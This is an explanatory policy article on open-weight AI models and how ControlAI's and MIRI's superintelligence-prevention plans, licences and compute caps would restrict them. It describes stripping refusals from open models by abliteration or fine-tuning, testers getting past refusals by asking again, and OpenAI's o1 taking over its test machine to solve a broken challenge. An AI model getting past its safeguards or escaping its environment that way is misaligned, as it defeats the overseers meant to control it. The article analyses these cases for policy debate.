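# Plans to restrict AI that leave little or no room for open general-purpose models

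## What open release means and why it cannot be undone

In an open release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and many others release such open-weight models, and startups, universities and governments build on them. Since 2024, several groups worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far above human level, have published plans to keep anyone from building it. Few of these plans appear to ban open release explicitly, but their caps, licences and liability rules would leave little or no room for open general-purpose models.

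### Weights, training and use

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes hours to download over a fast internet connection. Copying the model therefore requires far less equipment than training it, which takes a large data centre.

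Most companies at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time, keep their weights on their own servers. Customers use the models through a website or from their own software through an API (application programming interface), and never receive the weights. Moonshot first offered its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, this way and later released the weights. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that on 23 October 2026 customers could reach the model only through the company's API, and that Moonshot had promised the full weights by 4 November. Before it released the weights, Moonshot could still have taken the model offline.

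There are options between closed and fully open release. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes staged releases and arrangements that give weights to vetted researchers but not to the public. "Open-weight" also means less than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code, so an outsider cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The missing data and code matter little for questions of control, because the weights are enough to run the model and retrain it.

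A general-purpose model can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, writes software, analyses company finances and looks for security flaws. A narrow model does one task or works in one field. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence but can't help with a contract or a computer program. Either kind can be open or closed, and anyone can download AlphaFold 2's weights too.

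Regulators who want to draw a line before a model exists usually reach for training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps spent on training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens),

where parameters are, near enough, the weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The six stands for roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weight. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. (For models that use only part of their weights on each token, as many recent ones do, only the active part counts.)

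The compute used in a model's first big training run is at best a rough guide to its capability, partly because developers train the model further afterwards. This post-training ranges from fine-tuning on chosen examples to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and its weights are adjusted based on a score for each attempt. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3. The Chinese developer Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 for GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, and said that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A rule that counted only the first run would have treated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 as the same.

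Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, and it needs its own hardware. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Published weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines, which Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, treats as a commercial reason for releasing them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to help produce about 800,000 worked examples, then fine-tuned much smaller models on them. The smaller models gained a good part of R1's reasoning skill. They were open models from Alibaba and Meta, and neither company had a say in how DeepSeek used them.

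### What the developer gives up

A company that keeps its model weights private can close a customer's account, scan traffic for signs of an attack, tighten a filter overnight or withdraw a model. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* how releasing the weights permanently removes these options. They are lost for different reasons, and some are lost more completely than others.

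A developer cannot recall a released model once other people have copies. It can delete its files from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but people who have already downloaded them can pass them on. Mistral, a French company, published its Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a protocol in which users' computers send pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central host to receive a takedown request. NTIA notes that the largest models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal measures are easier to enforce. A copy of Kimi K3, for example, is unusable without the machines to run it. Control over hardware therefore gives authorities some leverage over the largest models, but that leverage weakens with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics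 chips match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

Developers cannot monitor how an open model is used when people run it on their own computers. A hospital can use one this way without patient data leaving the building or the developer seeing its requests, and a criminal group gets the same privacy. The developer also cannot screen these requests or ban these users, because it no longer controls access to the model.

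Once a model is released openly, its developer also can't update the safeguards on copies people already have. If someone finds a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, a closed developer can respond for every customer at once. An open developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it, and anyone with bad intentions has a reason to keep the old one. Filters outside the model don't help, because whoever runs it can leave them out. That leaves the safeguards trained into the weights, mainly refusals of harmful requests. AISI found these a weak barrier even when the weights hadn't been altered. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

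Fine-tuning can remove a model's habit of refusing harmful requests, and it costs a small fraction of what the original training did and takes much less expertise. One popular method, "abliteration", finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, gives the example of gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had delayed the release for extra safety tests and had fine-tuned a copy for malicious tasks to see how bad the result would be. It judged the danger no greater than that of other existing models. Hundreds of abliterated versions have appeared since the release. Users can also do similar damage by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safety training without anyone noticing. A licence can forbid misuse,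 but enforcement is weak. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

Researchers are looking for safeguards that still work after a model's weights are published. The goals in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include reliable "unlearning", which would erase a dangerous ability from the weights, and, in case prevention fails, tools for tracing harmful models in circulation. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list 16 unsolved problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and find little research on safety tools made for open models. Critics say existing techniques either remove some of the model's useful abilities or can be defeated by a determined user. For now, developers cannot be sure of having any influence over a model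 once they publish it.

Closed models are not secure either. People jailbreak them, and some companies let customers fine-tune them through an API, but with a closed model the company can still act afterwards.

This permanence is also much of what users value. Businesses and laboratories can keep using a downloaded model unchanged, whereas the provider of a closed model can change it, raise its price or retire it. Safety researchers benefit too, since some of AISI's own work on how models function internally requires access to weights. Most modification is ordinary. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report, as cited in the Chinese news article 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). A rule that prevented abliterated copies by banning release would also prevent these derivatives.

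### Open models in December 2026

How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. He uses a benchmark index designed for comparisons over time and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December; by that date the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Earlier flagship releases fall in a similar range, with Llama 3.1 405B trailing by 71 days at release and DeepSeek-R1 by 130.

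Other measures give somewhat different answers. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2, a leading open model from June 2026, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The index that Willison cited at Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch ranked it ahead of every closed model but one. Benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the open ones struggled even with the well-defined tasks. These comparisons also exclude models that the leading companies have built but not released, so open models are probably further behind the true frontier than the published lags suggest.

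The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* presents results from Epoch AI's specialised index, published on 16 October 2026, which placed the top open model six to seven months behind the leading closed models. That open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The closed leaders had already reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

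AISI's results from the summer show why any single figure for this gap should be treated with some caution. On short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. These gaps were mostly smaller than the six to ten months that AISI had measured for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI's tests of the same model found a lag of four months in cyber ability and six in general ability, which reverses the usual order. All the measured gaps are several months long but shorter than a year. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the safeguards.

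The leading open models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first on Raschka's general measure, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 ranks first on Epoch AI's cyber index. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December. On 3 December it was 177 days behind the closed frontier, roughly twice Kimi's lag. Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's summer report in the financial outlet 华尔街见闻. A restriction that bound only American companies would therefore not cover the top-ranked open models.

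Most open-model downloads, though, are of models thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. According to the same account, models with fewer than a billion parameters make up 83% of Hugging Face downloads for which the model's size is known, and those with more than 100 billion make up 1%.

### The reasoning behind the restrictive plans

The plans to prevent superintelligence share an argument based on this loss of control. Its premise is that general capability is itself the danger. A system that is good enough at programming, planning and persuasion could slip out of its makers' control or overpower them, and filtering out particular knowledge, such as knowledge about pathogens, would not prevent this. Safety then depends on somebody still being able to inspect, limit or switch off the system after it exists. Nobody can reliably do this once a general-purpose model has been freely copied.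 A regulator cannot find every hard drive that holds a copy, even if it withdraws the company's licence, and others can train any copy into something stronger than the developer ever tested. However, the argument applies to a model only if that model, or something others could make from it, comes near the dangerous level, and people who accept the premise can disagree about where that level lies.

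Four plans turn this reasoning into rules in different ways. *A Narrow Path*, by the London campaign group ControlAI, proposes licences for large training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published treaty drafts in 2025 that would cap new training internationally. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, combines caps on compute with strict rules on liability. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that came before the US Congress in 2026, would prohibit superintelligence.

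## ControlAI's A Narrow Path and its licences for large training runs

ControlAI, a nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded and directs, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. *A Narrow Path* assumes that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and proposes a three-phase plan to stop anyone from building it for at least 20 years. In Phase 0 (Safety), countries would pass laws and set up regulators to block its development. Phase 1 (Stability) would add international institutions so that rivalry between states doesn't undo those laws. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), researchers would develop a science of intelligence and use it to build "transformative" AI that could automate most work while staying under human control.

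Miotti explained the reasoning that same month in an interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The 20-year figure is partly a way for the authors to check their own plan, by supposing that every measure is in force and asking whether they would really expect two decades without superintelligence. Miotti also thinks governments need roughly that long to build new institutions, while superintelligence might be three to fifteen years away.

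Miotti wants to act early because developers can predict little about what a new model will be able to do. They know that ten times the compute will give a stronger model, but they don't know at what size a model will start to program at a given level or become good at persuading people. Sometimes they discover an ability a year after release. An engineer calculates how many cars a bridge can bear before anyone builds it, then adds a margin. If AI developers could do the same, Miotti would draw a line a safe distance below superintelligence and allow everything under it. Since they can't, he wants several overlapping rules, so that if one fails another still holds. The argument is stronger for open models, because a company that discovers a dangerous ability a year after release can still restrict a closed model but not an open one.

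Miotti does not want to stop AI development in general. Even without superintelligence, he expects AI to automate the vast majority of labour.

### Four safety conditions

Phase 0 has four conditions: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs that can break out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence. Miotti treats the first two as the foundation for everything else, because an AI that can improve itself or escape the computer it runs on can also get around any other limits its makers set.

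To keep its ban on AIs improving AIs from covering ordinary software, *A Narrow Path* coins the term "found systems" for programs produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. A language model is a found system because training finds its weights, but a spreadsheet program isn't. Under the rule, one found system may not improve another. Miotti's example of a clear violation is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. The rule would still allow people to improve AI themselves, hand-written code to optimise other hand-written code, Nvidia to design chips with AI, and AI companies to have a model transcribe their meetings. Miotti would leave less clear cases to the courts.

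This condition drew the sharpest objection when ControlAI announced the plan on an online forum. One commenter argued that it protects against few threats that the other three conditions miss, and that it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the found-systems definition limits the rule to a very small part of AI activity and does not affect most harmless software. The commenter answered that nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, seems to be a found system. The definition exempts most of the software industry, but it puts most of the burden on AI companies. Miotti noted in the interview that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their current models to speed up work on the next ones, so the rule would have changed how they worked immediately.

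The restriction would also affect open-model developers, because distillation is hard to describe as anything other than one found system improving another. DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to train smaller models.

In ControlAI's policy briefs, the condition on breakout also bars an AI system from reaching outside systems or networks, even with permission, if the regulator judges that degree of access unsafe. Miotti's example of a small breakout comes from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in September 2024. OpenAI set the model a hacking challenge that turned out to be broken. The model gained control of the virtual machine where the test was running, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It never left the server, but it got past one of the barriers around it. Miotti would make companies prove that their models can't get past such barriers.

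An "unbounded" AI is one whose developer can't show in advance what it is unable to do. Developers of narrow models such as AlphaFold can usually show this easily. A model trained only on cancer scans, for example, won't hack anything. General-purpose models are harder to bound, but Miotti thinks it is possible in principle. A developer might, for example, demonstrate that a model never saw any chemistry in training and hasn't learned it some other way. ControlAI's briefs call this a safety case, a robust argument for why the AI won't use certain "capabilities of concern". The standard example of such a capability is helping to make biological weapons. The developer chooses how to make the argument.

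The briefs state the remaining limit, on general intelligence, as a ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. Nobody can measure that directly, so the plan uses training compute as a proxy. As a backup, the regulator would treat a model that outperforms human remote workers as if it had crossed the compute threshold. This is meant to catch models that become much more capable through better algorithms while staying under the threshold. Another forum commenter saw algorithmic progress as the plan's main weakness, arguing that monitoring large data centres won't easily block it. The remote-worker test is a reasonable answer, provided the regulator can test models before developers release them.

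### The three licences

ControlAI condensed Phase 0 into a short brief for legislators. The general version is *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, and there are also American and British versions. All three propose turning a government's existing AI safety or security institute into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
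| Training | Developers planning a training run above 10^25 FLOP | Present detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut down a system that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s | Track their hardware and check who their customers are |
| Application | Developers building applications on a licensed model | Keep any modifications within the safety rules; in the American version, also declare the purposes and sectors of use |

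The training threshold applies to large developers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would have needed a licence, since its training used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The compute threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s is equivalent to about a hundred H100s, each of which performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Many universities and mid-sized companies own or rent that much computing power.

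Most application licences would be a formality, because the regulator would automatically approve any application that brought no significant upgrade in capability. In the American version, the new application must also be substantially similar to one that already has a licence, and it would still need any approval its sector requires. According to a footnote, ControlAI wants developers to declare a purpose because a company could otherwise build a dangerous general-purpose model, get it approved for one narrow use and avoid the rules for all other uses.

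Under ControlAI's plan, the regulator would monitor a model before, during and after development. If a developer broke one of the four prohibitions, the regulator could revoke its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges against it. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of any model or application. In the most extreme cases, the full plan would also let a regulator dissolve a company and auction its assets.

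It is less clear who would shut a model down. A commenter on the forum post suggested giving the switch to the regulator, because a shutdown is costly for the developer or the cloud provider, which might make them slow to act. The commenter then concluded that A Narrow Path probably intends this eventually, through controls built into the chips, with shutdown by companies as a stopgap. In either arrangement, someone must control the machines that run the model.

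### Publishing the weights of a licensed model

The three briefs do not mention open weights, either to ban or to permit their publication, so any restriction on publishing them has to follow from the duties that come with the licences. Suppose a developer holds a training licence for a general-purpose model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to put the weights online.

A developer that releases its model's weights could still meet the duties that end at release: writing a risk plan, securing its data centre during training, letting the regulator test the finished model, and stopping the run if the tests go badly. It could also keep obeying orders about its own servers.

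A developer that published its model couldn't shut down the copies on other people's machines, which would be most of them. The licence asks for shutdown procedures in case a model turns out to pose an unacceptable risk. A developer might argue that these need only cover the systems it operates, but that would defeat their purpose. It would do better to argue that its model will never pose such a risk, so no one will need to shut it down, though that argument would depend entirely on the safety case.

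A safety case for a closed model can lean on filters, account checks and trained refusals. For an open model, the developer would have to show instead that the model lacks the dangerous ability and that nobody could add it cheaply. Miotti's imaginary model with no chemistry in its training data would meet the first half of this test. Whether it met the second would depend on how much chemistry a determined user could teach it through fine-tuning, and a general-purpose model is by design good at learning new subjects. (The American brief has a slip here that reverses the condition, so that it forbids systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made". The other two versions make the intention clear.)

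The rule on breakout raises a similar difficulty because it depends on a designated environment, and a published model doesn't have one. Whoever downloads the model decides whether to connect it to the internet, a company network or hacking tools. The original developer can show the regulator that the model behaved well in a test environment, but that is little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

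A company that fine-tunes a published model and sells the result would need its own application licence, and the original developer would break no rule if that company never applied. But the regulator would have trouble finding everyone who should apply. Most licensing schemes of this kind work because the supplier knows its customers, and an open developer doesn't know who has the weights. The briefs also contain no test for classifying abliteration. It undoes the safety work on which the original licence depended, but it adds no knowledge or skill to the model, so a user could claim that it involves no capability upgrade and qualifies for automatic approval.

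It is also unclear whether publishing weights counts as an application. If it does, an American developer would have to declare the purposes and sectors for which people will use the model. A truthful declaration for an open general-purpose model would have to cover every purpose and sector, which is close to what the American footnote is meant to prevent.

After publication, the regulator could still revoke the developer's licence and prosecute, and the threat alone would probably deter most companies. It could also order licensed data centres to stop hosting the model, which would end most commercial use. Private use would be harder to stop. Even Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A group could run it on well under a hundred chips, including some extra for working memory, and never need a compute licence.

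The briefs would probably end open release of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, but they don't ban it explicitly, and the outcome would depend on the regulator. The text would let a regulator approve the release of a model it thought harmless even after modification, or refuse every release by citing the shutdown procedures.

### What stays free below the threshold

Developers don't need a training licence for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and people who build on those models don't need an application licence, because that requirement covers only applications of licensed models. The exemption includes fairly large models. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The licensing rules would not prevent the developer from publishing that model or anyone from modifying it.

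The four prohibitions still apply to models below the thresholds, as ControlAI says explicitly. Two of them would rarely affect developers of small models, which are unlikely to surpass human intelligence in general or to escape their environment. The ban on AIs improving AIs would affect these developers more often, because small open models are often trained on the outputs of larger ones. The ban on unbounded AIs is the broadest. Read literally, it forbids anyone to develop or deploy a system of any size without a safety case for its capabilities of concern. Few developers of small general-purpose models could produce a safety case that still held after users had modified the weights.

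ControlAI probably doesn't intend that result. It presents the prohibitions as a list of "specific high-risk AI behaviours", and a regulator would presumably ask for a safety case only where there was reason to suspect a dangerous ability. But the wording leaves this to the regulator as well. The remote-worker test could also bring a small but unusually capable model under the licensing system. Since nobody has to notify the regulator about a run below 10^25 FLOP, it might first learn of such a model when the weights appeared online, and by then testing the model would be easy but too late to matter.

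The licences also leave a gap for models trained abroad. A Chinese developer doesn't need a British or American training licence to train in China. If it publishes the model, a London company that builds on it isn't using a licensed model as the briefs are worded, so it may not need an application licence either. This would be common, because the top-ranked open models are Chinese. The prohibitions and the compute licence would still apply in Britain. The plan addresses the gap in Phase 1.

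### International limits and the problem of China

Phase 1 would add an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would monitor the world's AI chips and check that each country enforces the safety conditions and runs a licensing system. A separate international laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would do research too advanced for private companies, with security like that of a national defence project.

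The compute limits in this phase apply to data centres as well as to training runs. Miotti borrows the idea of breakout time from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to build a bomb if it abandoned its commitments. For AI the lower bound is simple:

breakout time ≥ compute needed for the forbidden training run ÷ top speed of the data centre.

At the national thresholds, for example, a data centre limited to 10^17 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. In practice it would take longer, because training rarely uses more than about half of a chip's nominal speed. Miotti described the international cap as "pretty high", so it would allow much larger facilities and would have to be compared with a larger forbidden run. The cap is meant to force a cheater either to smuggle in chips or to wait for years, which gives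 inspectors time to notice. Splitting a run across many sites would get around the cap, but Miotti expects slow connections between the sites to make this inefficient, and he would have other countries sanction anyone who tried it.

Non-proliferation is one of the stated conditions of Phase 1. When the interviewer asked Miotti whether it would set bounds on open-sourcing AI, he said that with sufficiently powerful systems, "we cannot have them spread across the planet and ungoverned". He reasoned that the world's eight billion people include terrorists and others who want to cause harm, and that there are rogue states as well. For people who dislike government control, he argued that if dangerous AI were in every home, the only way to stay safe would be to watch every home, so controlling a few large data centres now would avoid a great deal of surveillance later.

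This is the clearest statement of ControlAI's position, and it is conditional. Miotti objected to open release "at a certain level of capability", but he didn't say what that level is or whether any model had reached it at the time. The surveillance argument also depends on that level. If today's open models are well below it, releasing them creates no need for intrusive monitoring.

GUARD's results would not be open either. The interviewer asked whether a country such as Nigeria would receive the benefits of joining, since most advances can be used for harm as well as good. Miotti answered that GUARD would release only research it had proved safe, and that some of it might go only to member governments. *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025), an entry in a June 2025 exercise that invited participants to attack the plan, argues that the incentives for states to sign are too weak and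 the licensing framework is unfair. Open models strengthen that criticism, because a country without its own AI industry can now download a model close to the frontier for free, but under the plan it would depend on what GUARD chose to share.

Red-teaming has also found that the plan's reliance on independent national regulators looks unrealistic in China. Chinese regulators answer to the central government and face pressure from local officials and the companies they oversee. They could follow the treaty at first, then make small concessions, such as under-reporting a training run or testing a favoured model leniently, until a lab was close to superintelligence without anyone having formally abandoned the treaty. Local officials have strong reasons to protect a successful AI company. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong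 under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, and this changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A lab could also train several models that each stay below the threshold and merge them afterwards. China also has less to lose by leaving a treaty as it becomes able to make its own advanced chips.

The critique leaves open the possibility of an agreement with China. It mainly suggests replacing the demand for independence with one for competence and outside verification. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way. Its regulators are part of the state apparatus, and the IAEA carries out inspections alongside them.

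ControlAI seems to have issued no formal reply, but Miotti had addressed some of these points in 2024. He wanted countries to monitor one another as well as answer to the agency, and he hoped for chips that could confirm whether a training run had a valid licence. Both measures would help even if a national regulator were weak. ControlAI also treats the regulator's independence as negotiable in its briefs. The British brief places the regulator under a government department, while the American one recommends an independent agency but accepts that Congress might prefer to keep it inside the Department of Commerce. The point about China's incentives to leave a treaty is harder to answer. Miotti's main reply was that the alternative to cooperation is war between nuclear powers, which makes a treaty desirable but gives less reason to expect it to last.

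### ControlAI and open models from 2023 to 2026

The plan grew out of a stricter proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a complete draft treaty that Miotti wrote while at the AI company Conjecture. Above 10^24 FLOP, the Moratorium Threshold, states would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems, civilian or military. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, anyone developing or using a system would have to show that they were following safeguards such as information security and outside audits. States would review the thresholds at least once a year, and Miotti expected them to come down as algorithms improved. An international agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

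The treaty doesn't mention open weights by name either, but its terms cover them more directly. It would ban the transfer and possession of models above 10^24 FLOP, which would make it illegal to publish their weights or keep a downloaded copy. In the band below, users as well as developers would have to show safeguards, which would be nearly impossible to enforce for a model that anyone can download. The largest version of Llama 2, Meta's open model of that year, would have been in this band, at about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The treaty's emergency plans fit closed models better. Miotti's example of how to stop a dangerous model from spreading is to withdraw access to its API.

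By October 2024 the main compute threshold for national law had risen from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Training runs above it would need a licence, whereas the treaty would have imposed a ban. The briefs also do not make possession an offence. At least on paper, these changes loosened the restrictions on open models. Compute thresholds had become a standard tool by then. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty built around its own compute threshold.

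ControlAI appears to have kept the same position on open models since then, while talking less about how licensing would work. The British brief has the same thresholds as the other versions, and it dates from 2025 or later because it uses the name AI Security Institute, which the government adopted in February 2025. The public campaign now concentrates on prohibiting the development of superintelligence, as its main page, *Superintelligent AI*, demands. The group counts more than 125 UK lawmakers among its supporters. In September, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot. Two weeks earlier, Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, had reported on bills to prohibit superintelligence in the United States and Britain.

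The particular developers the group criticises are often closed ones. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge and Miotti (2026) attacked OpenAI over reports that it had disbanded the team responsible for judging whether its models are too dangerous.

ControlAI's definition of superintelligence has also changed. The briefs would ban any system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, while the campaign page describes AI that is "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", a much higher threshold. A law that prohibited only AI that powerful would not stop a developer from training and publishing another model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The licensing scheme in the briefs, which ControlAI has not publicly withdrawn, would require that developer to get permission first.

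## MIRI's 2025 treaty drafts and their ceiling on new training

ControlAI's briefs would require a licence for very large training runs. MIRI wants governments to ban such runs worldwide, along with many smaller ones. Its drafts would stop developers from training new general-purpose models on the scale of today's leading open ones. Although the drafts don't forbid anyone to publish a model's weights, developers would have no new models on that scale to release.

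### Three texts from 2025

The earliest of MIRI's three texts, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025), is a research agenda that compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They could leave development to private companies with light regulation, the United States could race ahead with a national project, or rival states could hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher call these three reckless and favour the fourth, which is to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, followed by a halt that might last decades.

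The agenda treats open release as part of the danger. If nothing changes, Barnett and Scher expect developers to publish highly capable models, which could help malicious people make biological weapons. They also worry about models that can't do much harm directly but are good at AI research, because these let more groups work at the frontier, which makes it harder to get all of them to stop.

The second text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is a full treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published in September 2025. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reworked the treaty into *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

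Both versions cap new training runs at 10^24 FLOP and require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to move it to a monitored site. According to a footnote to the book's treaty, 16 chips is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe, but "likely still safe for some time yet". The later version changed who decides and how much research the ban covers.

| | September treaty | November agreement |
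|---|---|---|
| Governing body | A new agency with a 15-seat council, which decides most things by majority | A council of the United States and China, each with a veto |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, and 30 days without a reply counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing, on site |
| Techniques allowed in those runs | No list | Only techniques on an official whitelist |
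| Restricted research on AI methods | Any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, and all work on AI beyond machine learning | Improvements that would take general-purpose AI significantly closer to superintelligence or drastically cut the compute it needs |

For developers of small open models, the November agreement is stricter about training and looser about research than the September treaty. Under the September treaty, a laboratory could start a training run if it heard nothing from the agency for a month, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. Under the November agreement, it cannot start without approval. The September treaty restricted all research into training methods for consumer hardware, which would have included much of what people do with open models at home. The November agreement restricts decentralised training only where it would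 let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored sites or evade the compute limits.

The change of governing body matters most to other countries. The September treaty gave seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and to ten elected members. In November, Scher and colleagues gave control to the two countries that lead in AI, partly because a small council can change the rules quickly. Other countries could join the council later, but until then a country such as France or India could only recommend amendments.

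### A ban above 10^24 FLOP and inspectors below it

The November agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by their capabilities, but like Miotti they think nobody can predict those capabilities before training, so they limit compute instead. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the agreement presumes that it is trying to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose.

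The first limit is the Strict Threshold. No government may carry out or permit a new training run above 10^24 FLOP. The count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, and developers can't shrink it by using lower-precision arithmetic. (A separate and lower limit, the Strict Post-training Threshold, applies to further training of existing models.)

This ceiling is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Llama 3.1 405B used about 38 times the permitted amount. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training a model with 11 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, leaving almost nothing for post-training. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they don't expect current methods to produce anything dangerous, with a margin for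 better methods. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have.

Training runs below the ceiling but above 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) need permission. The developer must first send the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's international staff of experts, a report with all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Staff examine the data under supervision and may refuse the run if they don't get enough access. Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the training site and check that the code uses only whitelisted techniques. Either country's inspectors can refuse written approval or demand changes. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

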